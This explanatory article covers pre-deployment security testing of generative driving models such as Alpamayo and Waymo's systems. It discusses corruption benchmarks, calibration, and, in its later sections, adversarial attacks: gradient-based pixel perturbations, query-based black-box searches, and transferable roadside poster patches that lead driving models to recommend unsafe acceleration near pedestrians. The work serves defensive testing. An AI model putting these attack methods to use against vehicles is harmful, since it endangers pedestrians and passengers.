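# Security testing and validation of generative AI models before deployment in safety-critical transport

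## Generative models in vehicles and what a test before deployment must show

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new content, such as text, images or a planned movement, from patterns learned in training data. Developers of self-driving and driver-assistance technology now use such models to interpret road scenes, plan a car's path and build simulated worlds for testing the car. Security testing and validation before deployment means finding a model's failures in a laboratory, a simulator or a closed test area, and gathering evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to release.

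A generative model is only one part of the system that drives a vehicle. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, from the sensors to the controllers that turn the wheels. A robotaxi has an ADS and needs nobody at the wheel. A driver-assistance system may steer and brake in much the same way, but a human has to supervise it and take over when it errs. Both kinds of vehicle can use the same kind of generative model. With driver assistance, the supervising driver might correct the model's mistake, but in a robotaxi the mistake will affect how the vehicle drives unless another part of the system stops it.

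### Where the models sit

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, such as a description of a road scene or a driving decision. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a VLM, which it trained using Google's Gemini, to inform the rest of its driving software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. Even if the lane past it is physically clear, the VLM contributes a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a VLM on its own is too slow for real-time control and its spatial reasoning is too weak, so a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar data handles the moment-to-moment driving.

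A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text as input and produces actions. In vehicles, the output is usually a planned trajectory, sometimes with written reasoning.

A world model is a generative model that predicts or renders how a scene develops. Developers use world models mostly to simulate driving before a car reaches the road. Waymo turns recorded street scenes into synthetic camera and lidar data, with text prompts that set the weather and the time of day. An error in such a model can let poor driving software pass a test, even though the error does not directly steer a car. Waymo also builds its driving software, its simulator and its automated critic (the model that grades the driving) on one foundation model. The company presents this as a strength, but it also means that all three could fail in the same situations, which is a reason to want some evidence from tests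 that don't rely on that foundation model.

Waymo's Ojai vehicles carry Gemini as a language assistant that adjusts the air conditioning or finds a coffee shop for passengers. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), the assistant works entirely independently of the driving software, which a tester would need to check. Other assistants are less separate from vehicle control. The trade site News18a describes smart glasses from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that let an owner give spoken parking commands. An assistant for a dispatcher or a traffic controller would affect vehicles through that person's decisions, so a test would have to include the person.

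### Alpamayo as a worked example

Alpamayo is a family of driving VLAs from the chip maker NVIDIA. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues chose Alpamayo for their study of attacks, *ReasonBreak* (2026), because they knew of no other public driving VLA from industry that combined structured reasoning, trajectories and reproducible tests. NVIDIA described the design of the first version, which has about 10 billion parameters, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and has since renamed that version Alpamayo 1 Nano.

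By default, four cameras facing forward and to the sides each supply four frames from the last 0.4 seconds. The model also receives the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a user's command. Version 1.5 adds navigation guidance. An encoder cuts each image into patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so sixteen images of that size would become 2,560.

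A VLM backbone processes all of this as one sequence and generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why, for instance that it should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. NVIDIA trained the backbone on data the company calls Chain of Causation. For each clip, human or automatic labellers picked the driving decision from a fixed list (such as yield, keep to the lane or stop at a red light) and then recorded its causes. They could cite only what the cameras had captured by the moment of decision, because explanations in earlier datasets sometimes referred to later events.

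The trajectory comes last. NVIDIA writes the whole sequence as

[images, own motion, reasoning, trajectory]

where each element depends on all those before it. The trajectory has 64 waypoints at intervals of 0.1 seconds, or 6.4 seconds of driving, each with a position and a heading. A second network of about 2 billion parameters, the "action expert", starts from random noise and refines it into a series of accelerations *a* and path curvatures *κ*. Simple equations of motion then convert these into positions. On a straight road, with time step Δ*T* = 0.1 s,

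*v*(next) = *v* + *a*Δ*T*, and *x*(next) = *x* + ½Δ*T*(*v* + *v*(next)).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres per second after one 0.1-second step, having moved 0.99 metres. NVIDIA adopted this representation because training on raw positions was sensitive to sensor noise. It also keeps the path within what a simple model of vehicle motion allows, but a smooth path can still lead into a pedestrian.

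The reasoning comes before the trajectory, so it can influence the trajectory, but testers need to measure whether it does. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to make the reasoning and trajectory more consistent, and reports a 37% improvement. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that when commands were corrupted, changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the trajectory. Testers should not accept a sensible explanation as proof that the trajectory is safe.

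NVIDIA reports urban road tests of the first version of Alpamayo, with a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output. However, its product notes of August 2026 describe the published models as "teachers" that run in data centres. Carmakers are to distil them by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and put the student in the car. Distillation is needed because the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and used about 72,000 mebibytes of memory at its peak with seven cameras, more than the 64 gigabytes on NVIDIA's in-vehicle computer. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027. A weakness that researchers find in the public teacher is a reason to test the student for it, but the student may have lost that weakness or acquired others.

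### Which makers use them on the road

Waymo is the clearest case of a generative model driving without a human. It distils its large models into smaller onboard ones, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories proposed by what Waymo calls the "generative ML model". *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) outlines the large model, which takes in text prompts and sensor data and uses a vision-language model (VLM) to pass "rationales" and text tokens to a decoder that outputs driving actions. In its two posts on its AI, Waymo does not say how large the onboard version is or how much of the VLM remains after distillation. The fleet had covered more than 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, but Waymo moved gradually from many specialised networks to a few large ones over the years those miles span, so they are not a test record of today's model. Waymo has also built EMMA, a Gemini-based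 model that turns camera images and text directly into waypoints. Vanhoucke presented it in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* with results on academic datasets, so it counts as research.

Li Auto was early to put generative models in privately owned cars, beginning a full rollout of an end-to-end driving network paired with a VLM in October 2024 (Gasgoo, *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA*, 2024). In a stock-exchange filing of March 2026, Li Auto states that two of its electric models, the i8 and i6, come standard with its own VLA. The company keeps changing the software in its cars, and each update is a new deployment. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* describes a January update that added reinforcement learning, and News18a reports that a later update brought a distilled second generation to nearly one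 million users.

XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, announced in March 2026 that robotaxis with its VLA 2.0 had begun tests on public roads and that global deliveries would start in 2027. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* gives an earlier date for the wider release. In XPENG's announcement (2026), the chief executive expects full autonomy within one to three years, but the disclaimer describes VLA 2.0 as a supervised system. The label "VLA" also needs care, because XPENG says it has removed the step in which older VLAs translate vision into language before acting. There may therefore be no written reasoning like Alpamayo's to test.

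There is less public evidence about other makers. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. This description of the architecture does not establish that a language model is on board or that a particular version is in public service. The link between Wayve and VLMs that appears in NVIDIA's notes is LingoQA, a research benchmark of questions about driving scenes.

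### What changes for the tester

Older driving software uses separate components to detect pedestrians, track cars and plan a path, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. NVIDIA's safety report contrasts this with a single model that takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory. The difference is one of degree, since the older components often contained neural networks too. But a pedestrian detector has a narrow task, and a tester can count the pedestrians it missed. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has to respond sensibly to whatever the cameras record, including scenes that nobody listed in the requirements.

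Accepting language as input exposes a vehicle's model to problems that a planner accepting only coordinates and speeds did not have. A user can misspell a command, or speech recognition can garble it in a noisy cabin. A model that processes text in images may also treat the words on a roadside sign as instructions.

Outputs also vary between runs. Alpamayo's action expert starts from random noise, so identical inputs can yield different trajectories. For one of its scores, NVIDIA samples six trajectories per scene and counts only the one closest to the recorded drive. This is reasonable for research into whether the model can find a good path, but it can overstate how well a car would drive, because a car follows only one path at a time. A single successful run is weak evidence, so the tester needs to repeat runs and measure the failure rate.

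The main difficulty is that nobody specified the model's behaviour. Engineers chose the training data and rewards from which it learned its responses. When it fails, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining to fix one scene may alter others. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the largest models "still hallucinate" and that in a car there is no chance to refresh and try again. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since stricter expectations favour the company with the longest record. NVIDIA, which sells the newer approach, similarly recommends in its safety report that generative models be surrounded with guardrails and good measures of uncertainty.

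### Three questions, and the terms for answering them

A test before deployment must show whether the model fails by accident, whether someone can make it fail, and whether it works throughout the conditions claimed for it. People often call all three "robustness", but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a certain smudge on a sign makes a model miss the sign, and the smudge occurs by chance once in a hundred million encounters. It hardly matters as an accident, but an attacker who finds it can paint it on a sign at a busy junction, where every passing car with that model will encounter it. A model might also resist every attack a laboratory tries and still be useless in snow, which matters if its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to work, includes snow.

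A corruption is a degradation of the input that nobody optimised to cause failure, such as fog or a lost camera. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or optimised to make the model fail. A misspelled command is a corruption if it was typed by accident, and an adversarial input if someone chose the misspelling to make the model fail.

A **threat model** is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the study by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, the attacker wants to shift Alpamayo's reasoning or trajectory, knows only the model's inputs and outputs, and can change the capitalization, word order or characters of a text command. The attacker cannot tamper with the cameras or insert new instructions. A test against this attacker therefore doesn't show whether a model would withstand an attacker who uses a printed sign.

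In **black-box** testing, the tester has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. In **white-box** testing, the tester also has the weights and can calculate which small change to an image would change the output most. Only Waymo's engineers can do this to Waymo's models, but anyone can do it to Alpamayo because its weights are published. A black-box result may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do to Alpamayo.

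An **open-loop test** uses recorded inputs, so the model's output does not change what it receives next. If a model plans a path 20 centimetres too far left in every frame of a recorded drive, the error stays at 20 centimetres, because the human driver stayed in the lane and each frame starts from the correct position. In a **closed-loop test**, the output moves the vehicle and so changes the next images. With the same model, the vehicle drifts, the model receives views unlike those in its training data, and the vehicle may recover or leave the road. Waymo makes a related criticism of replayed traffic, which does not react to the car.

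Closed-loop test results can depend on components other than the model being tested. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) connected four research VLMs to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The VLMs produce text, but the simulator needs numbers for steering, throttle and brake, so a second, general-purpose model translated each decision. Success rates ranged from about 3% to 13% and depended heavily on the translator. The driving model Dolphins succeeded on 10% of routes with one translator and 2.7% with another, using the same method of choosing controls. The scores are a reason for caution about good open-loop results, but they measure the combined performance of the VLM and its translator.

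**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attempts or scenes in which an attack meets its stated success condition. If an attack succeeds in 36 of 50 scenes, its ASR is 72%. An ASR is hard to interpret without its success condition, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues use different conditions for open-loop and closed-loop tests. In open-loop tests, they try many corrupted versions of a command and count a success if any one of them works, so the ASR depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of forty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In closed-loop tests, they draw one random corruption at each step, with no search, and count a success if the car's deviation exceeds that of an undisturbed run by more than a set threshold, on average over consecutive steps. With a threshold of one metre, if the car strays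 1.8 metres on average and the undisturbed run strays 0.5, the excess is 1.3 metres and the attack succeeds, whether or not the car hits anything.

The closed-loop figure arguably measures accidental failure, although it is labelled an attack, because nobody selected the corruptions. To interpret any such result, a reader needs to know who or what chose the input, and whether "success" meant a changed sentence, a displaced path or a crash.

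No single test covers all of this, and developers and regulators draw on several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Robustness checks on recorded scenes | Does the model fail when its input gets worse by accident? |
| Adversarial probing | Can someone who chooses the input, or who tampered with the training, make it fail? |
| Closed-loop simulation | Do errors grow into crashes or lane departures once the model moves the car? |
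| Physical trials | Do the failures still occur with real cameras, light and distances? |
| Validation against the ODD | Does the system work throughout the roads, weather, speeds and traffic claimed for it? |
| Road mileage | How often does the whole system fail in service, and what did earlier tests miss? |
| Design arguments | If the model fails, what stops the failure from reaching the road? |
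| Audits and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) | Does the evidence taken together support release? |

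## Robustness checks on recorded driving scenes

Robustness checks on recorded scenes test for accidental failures and need no vehicle, simulator or test track. Researchers take a public dataset of drives, degrade the camera images in software and measure how much worse the model does. They call the set of scenes, questions and scoring rules a corruption benchmark.

### How a corruption benchmark works

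The tester scores the model's output on each recorded scene against the known answer to a question, such as whether the car behind is turning, or against the path that the human driver took over the next few seconds. The tester runs the model on the clean recording and then on copies with fog, blur or a missing camera. Since nothing else in the scene changes, the difference between the scores measures the effect of the corruption.

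Most corruptions are short calculations on pixel values. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, make fog by blending each image *I* with a patchy mask *M*, whose values run from 0 to 1:

*I*(foggy) = (1 − *α*)*I* + *α* · 255 · *M*

The original image keeps 60% of its weight at *α* = 0.4 and 20% at *α* = 0.8, so a tester can raise *α* in steps to find where a model starts to fail. Mammen and colleagues instead drew *α* at random between those two values for each image, which gives an average result over many fog densities but does not show where failure starts. The formula ignores distance, whereas real fog hides far objects before near ones.

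Models start from different clean scores, so testers often report the relative degradation,

*D* = (*S*clean − *S*corrupted) / *S*clean.

In one fog test, people's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 33.3%, so *D* = 60 / 93.3, a relative loss of 64%. On the same type of question, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 59% to 61%, so *D* = −2 / 59, a relative gain of 3%. If these results are taken at face value, GPT-4o handles fog far better than people do.

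### DriveBench and the run without images

Those figures come from DriveBench, which Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built for *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* to test whether such scores can be trusted. They selected 200 moments from recorded drives and 1,261 questions about them. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how the car will steer and change speed. The fifteen corruptions include weather and lighting, water or dirt on the lens, failed cameras, blur and data transmission errors. With the degraded copies and extra questions about the corruptions, the benchmark has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs.

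Xie and colleagues tested twelve VLMs: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models, and two models fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. Most scored nearly the same on degraded images as on clean ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions fell from 59% on clean images to an average of about 57% across the fifteen corruptions, while people's fell from 93% to about 61%. The human figures are rough because people saw only 15 of the 200 moments, so one changed answer moves a score by almost seven points.

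As a control, Xie and colleagues then replaced every image with a black one, so that the model had only the text of the question. The other scores can only be interpreted by comparison with this text-only run. The table shows percentage accuracy on the perception questions, each of which had three options.

| | Clean | Darkness | Lost frames | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 | not tested |
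| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o did as well with no image as with a clean one. On the open-ended questions about prediction and planning, it kept about 95% of its clean-image score when the image was removed. If the image contributed nothing to the clean score, fog could not lower that score by obscuring the image, so the flat score under fog is not evidence of robustness.

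The models could guess well because the questions contained clues. Many named the camera and the object's coordinates, and a car near the centre of the rear camera's image is probably driving straight on. The answers were also unbalanced. In the dataset Xie and colleagues drew their scenes from, about 79% of the answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored 50% on the perception questions in every condition by always answering "going ahead". A tester can catch this by calculating in advance what a constant answer would score.

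The two models at the bottom of the table lost accuracy without images, but both fell below the 33% expected from random guessing, so they had probably stopped choosing valid options in many cases. The drop shows that the models react to a black image, but it is weaker evidence that they relied on the real images. A stronger control changes the scene so that the correct answer changes too. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) combines such changes to the weather with runs without images. The six open models in that study responded little to the changed scenes and still made confident decisions with no image.

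Accuracy can also penalise the safer response, because multiple-choice scoring marks "I cannot tell" as wrong even though a lucky guess counts as correct. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy in fog fell by nine points, and some models replied that they could not tell what the object was doing. The models often had the information to say so unprompted. One version of Qwen2-VL, for example, identified the weather corruption in 77% of questions that asked about it.

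An average score also doesn't show whether a model misses hazards or raises false alarms. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to rate the danger in road scenes. Most image corruptions led to missed hazards, but blocking part of the image caused false alarms. A missed hazard could mean hitting a pedestrian, while a false alarm could mean braking unnecessarily, so tests before deployment should count the two errors separately.

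Training can improve these scores. In the driving track of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with clean and corrupted images, the five winning teams differed most in their robustness to corruption, and those that combined reasoning examples with corruption-aware training data had the most stable results. A tester would still want to keep some types of corruption out of training, since a model can learn to handle the types it has seen and still fail on others.

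### Corrupted sensors and corrupted prompts

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories rather than answers to questions, because a wrong answer does not necessarily mean a wrong path. The benchmark corrupts 250 recorded scenes in eleven ways, and evaluating one model takes 64,559 predictions. Six of the corruptions affect the sensors, each at three severities: darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. The other five affect the text prompt: wrong characters, missing words, a spoken command from the driver, conversation in the cabin, and a malicious instruction. The malicious instruction is strictly an adversarial input rather than a corruption.

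The benchmark has two basic measures. The L2 error is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human drove, over three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of predictions whose path would hit something in the recording. A model that writes its trajectory as text can also produce something that is not a trajectory at all, and the usual scoring leaves such outputs out. Liao and colleagues add a penalty for them:

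MCL2 = (L2 corrupted / L2 clean) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

A result of 100% means no change. They calculate a second score, MCC, in the same way from collision rates.

Sensor corruption moderately degraded the language-based planners' performance. The L2 error of DriveVLM, which Liao and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, rose from 0.69 metres to between 0.77 and 0.86. Corrupted prompts could do much more harm. Wrong characters raised DriveVLM's error to 1.83 metres, an MCL2 of 264%. Missing words raised the error of a camera-only version of the team's own model from 0.43 to 1.92 metres and its collision rate from 0.18% to 1.10%. The spoken commands and cabin conversation had little effect on the accuracy of most models' paths, but OpenEMMA, another rebuilt planner, gave no valid trajectory in about half of the cases with the conversation.

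Relative scores can mislead, so a buyer would want the absolute collision rates as well. In fog, OpenEMMA had an MCC of about 100%, while UniAD, a planner without a language model, had one of 431%. Yet their collision rates in fog were almost identical, at 0.57% and 0.56%. UniAD looks fragile because its collision rate on clean images was only 0.13%, compared with 0.58% for OpenEMMA.

The penalty for invalid outputs is also too mild. It can at most double the score, and the collision rate still excludes those outputs. Under the malicious instruction, the full version of the team's model, which adds lidar and radar, produced 2,916 invalid outputs, about half the total. Yet its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, and its MCC was 101%, about what it would be without an attack. Having no trajectory half the time is a serious failure in a moving car, so a test should report invalid outputs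 separately.

Liao and colleagues propose briefly retraining the model on 32 unlabelled test samples before the evaluation. This cut those 2,916 invalid outputs to 32 and halved the path error with missing words, from 1.35 to 0.67 metres. They tested their own method against their own reconstructions of rival planners, so the result needs independent replication. The main experiments also include no run without images. DriveVLM receives the last two seconds of the car's own motion, and on a straight road a planner could score well in any fog by continuing that motion.

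### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

Some errors are inevitable, so a developer might add a fallback that slows the car or switches to a simpler planner when the model's confidence drops below a threshold. The fallback works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. It tested six models on more than 18,000 questions about some 10,000 scenes, and also covered attacks, privacy and fairness. Each answer was followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" LLaVA-v1.6 gave a wrong answer and then confirmed it in 45.5% of all cases. DriveLM-Challenge, a model fine-tuned for driving, did so in only 1.2%, but it expressed doubt about nearly all its answers, including the correct ones, so the fallback would be active almost all the time. Results were similarly extreme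 when models were allowed to answer "I don't know". Dolphins never declined to answer, while GPT-4o-mini declined 88% of the questions about foggy scenes, although it had answered 68% of them correctly without that option.

These December 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Hua and colleagues reported no scores on clear versions of their bad-weather scenes, so a reader cannot separate the effect of fog from the difficulty of the scene. DriveBench compared clean and degraded copies of the same images and added a run without images, and RoboDriveBench tested trajectories instead of answers. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that general-purpose models were more trustworthy than driving specialists no longer holds as a rule, at least for accuracy. When Mammen and colleagues tested five newer models in October 2026, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 was the most accurate on one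 large set of questions and the least accurate on another.

Mammen and colleagues also replaced the question "are you sure?" with numerical measures of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

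ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 60 are right, its ECE is 30 points.

A fallback also depends on the model being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 50%. Mammen and colleagues calculated the AUROC from an uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer.

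They used four sets of questions and four corruptions: glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. They ran no text-only control, so it is unclear how many of those questions a model could answer from driving knowledge alone. The corruptions lowered accuracy more on NuScenes-QA-mini, which has 1,117 questions about objects, their number and their positions. The table gives the results on this set, in per cent, for clean images and images with glare.

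| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 67.0 → 60.0 | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 63.5 → 55.1 | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 64.7 → 52.1 | 29.5 → 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 61.6 → 54.9 | 23.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 19.1 → 21.9 |

On clean images, Gemma4 was right in 38% of cases and had an ECE of almost 55 points, which implies an average confidence of around 93% if it was overconfident throughout. The results for DriveFusionQA, a specialist driving model, show why one measure is not enough. With glare, its accuracy and ECE both improved slightly, but its AUROC fell by almost seven points, so its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Alpamayo had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE, but its AUROC on clean images was barely above chance. Mammen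 and colleagues tested Alpamayo through its question-answering function, so these results do not measure its trajectories.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the fallback takes over for the 100 with the lowest confidence. At an AUROC of 50%, the fallback would catch about ten of the errors, and the vehicle would act on the other 90. To catch 90 errors, the fallback would have to take over for about 900 decisions. Recalibration does not solve this, because scaling down the confidence of a consistently overconfident model improves its ECE but does not change how its answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

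Mammen and colleagues tested a method that strengthens the parts of an image a model already attends to. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the clean driving-theory questions by 7.4 points but made its confidence less reliable. In most settings, it also delayed each answer by up to about a second, which is too long for a planner that has to react within a fraction of a second.

### Language models as examiners, and other limits

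Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need a judge, and most benchmarks use another language model. Mammen and colleagues used GPT-4 for the open answers in NuScenes-QA-mini. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo with a detailed marking scheme and published examples of its grading failures. In one, the car should have kept its speed. When given the image, Qwen2-VL mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping and received 43 points out of 100. When given a black image instead, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and received 77.

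The mark also depends on what the examiner model is given. One GPT-4o answer scored 86 points when the examiner had only the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. GPT-4o's 95% score without images came from this kind of marking, so the exact figure is less reliable than the multiple-choice results, which support the same conclusion. Before relying on such scores, a tester should have people mark a sample of the answers and check that the examiner model agrees with them.

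All of these benchmarks are open-loop, so they don't penalize a model for hesitating for two seconds. *ICR-Drive* (2026) therefore tests instructions in closed-loop simulation, where a misreading can end in a missed route or a traffic infraction. Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran this kind of test when they gave Alpamayo corrupted commands in simulation.

Among the inputs in these benchmarks, only RoboDriveBench's malicious instruction and those in AutoTrust's attack tests were chosen to make a model fail. Tests by Hua and colleagues indicate how much that matters. On two datasets, LLaVA-v1.6 answered 61.5% of questions correctly with random noise in the images, but less than 0.1% on either dataset when the researchers used the model's weights to optimise the pixel changes. The optimised changes could be larger than typical noise, so the comparison is not exact, but they were too small for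 a person to notice.

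## Adversarial inputs and backdoors tested on recorded data

Random noise rarely produces the change that harms a model most, but an attacker can search for it. In an adversarial test on recorded data, the tester runs this search by altering a recorded scene, within a stated limit, to find the change that makes the model's output worst. Testing for backdoors requires other methods, because the attacker has already tampered with the training and the input that causes the failure may look ordinary.

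### The test as an optimisation

For a single image, the tester looks for the change *δ* that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *x* is the recorded image, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer or path. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. The image is stored as a list of colour values between 0 and 255. The change to value number *i* is *δ*ᵢ, and no value may change by more than *ε*. To provoke a particular failure, such as a decision to accelerate, a tester replaces *y* with that output and minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

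The limit on changes to the image is part of the threat model. A small *ε* across the whole image represents an attacker who can alter the camera's data on its way to the model and wants nobody to notice. To represent an attacker who puts up a poster, the tester lets the pixels inside a rectangle take any colour and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

In a white-box test, the tester can calculate the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The tester moves each value by a small step *α* in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the calculation on the new image:

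new *δ* = clip(*δ* + *α* · sign(∇*L*), −*ε*, *ε*)

Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there. This repeated procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the single-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

The search stops after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as the output meets the success condition. Stopping too early can make a weak model look strong. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used 20 steps in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*. When they tried between 5 and 40, the attack generally grew stronger with more steps. In the first stage of their attack, they allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 but moved it by only 1 per step. If the search starts from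 the original image, 20 such steps can change a value by at most 20. Testers therefore need to report the limit, the step size and the number of steps.

### Queries and the number of tries

A tester without access to the weights can estimate the gradient from the model's answers. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, did this to design printed patches for roadside advertisements. In each round, they tested 40 slightly different versions of a patch and shifted the patch towards the versions that brought the model's answer closer to a chosen unsafe one. Over 150 rounds, this took about 6,000 queries per patch.

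That figure may be too low. Fernandez and colleagues scored each version of the patch under five random changes of position, brightness and contrast, so that it would still work when the view changed. If each of the five needed its own query, the total would be 30,000.

The number of tries matters too, since a 5% chance of success per independent try grows to about 87% over forty tries. In general, with a chance *p* per try and *k* tries,

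ASR(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that fails on 1% of tries reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of 87% after 200 tries. A model that reaches the same ASR after 40 tries fails about five times as often on each try. ASRs can therefore be compared only if each is reported with its query budget, the number of tries allowed.

Real tries are seldom independent. If 5% of scenes always fail and the rest never do, forty tries per scene still give an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. In an optimised search, each query improves the next, so the ASR can rise faster than the formula for independent tries predicts. Testers can plot the measured ASR against the number of queries instead of assuming independence.

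A developer would not stop the attacker in the patch study by limiting the number of queries to its own model, because the attacker sends thousands of queries to a model in a laboratory and then puts up one poster. Every passing car is another chance for the poster to work.

### Transfer from a model the tester owns

The poster attack depends on transfer, meaning that the tester builds it on a surrogate, a model they own or can query freely, and then applies it unchanged to the target. This can work because models trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features. The method suits an attacker who does not know which model an approaching car uses.

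Fernandez and colleagues, who presented their work in April 2026, measured transfer among three research driving VLMs that use different image encoders and combine vision and language differently: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, with the patch on a bus shelter, or drove along a highway at 85 km/h past a billboard. The researchers took a frame every half second and counted the attack as successful when the model recommended the unsafe action. At the crossing, that meant accelerating or keeping speed when a pedestrian was in the way. The score records the model's recommendations, not the car's movements, although the researchers call the tests closed-loop.

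The table gives the percentage of successes at the crossing. Each row is a patch, and each column is the model that saw it.

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Fernandez and colleagues summarise such results as a transfer rate, which is a patch's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. For example, the patch made for OmniDrive had a success rate of 84.4% on OmniDrive and 61.7% on Dolphins, which gives a transfer rate of 73%. Their headline range of 73% to 91% consists of these ratios. Transferred patches worked in a smaller share of frames at the crossing, between 58% and 72%.

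One of the ratios also looks wrong. LeapVAD's patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%), so the transfer rate is 101% by the paper's definition. The paper gives 85%, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. The highway results contain the same error. After correction, attacks at the crossing transfer to OmniDrive at the highest average rate, about 89%, whereas the paper ranks it lowest. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that OmniDrive's different image encoder gives it partial protection.

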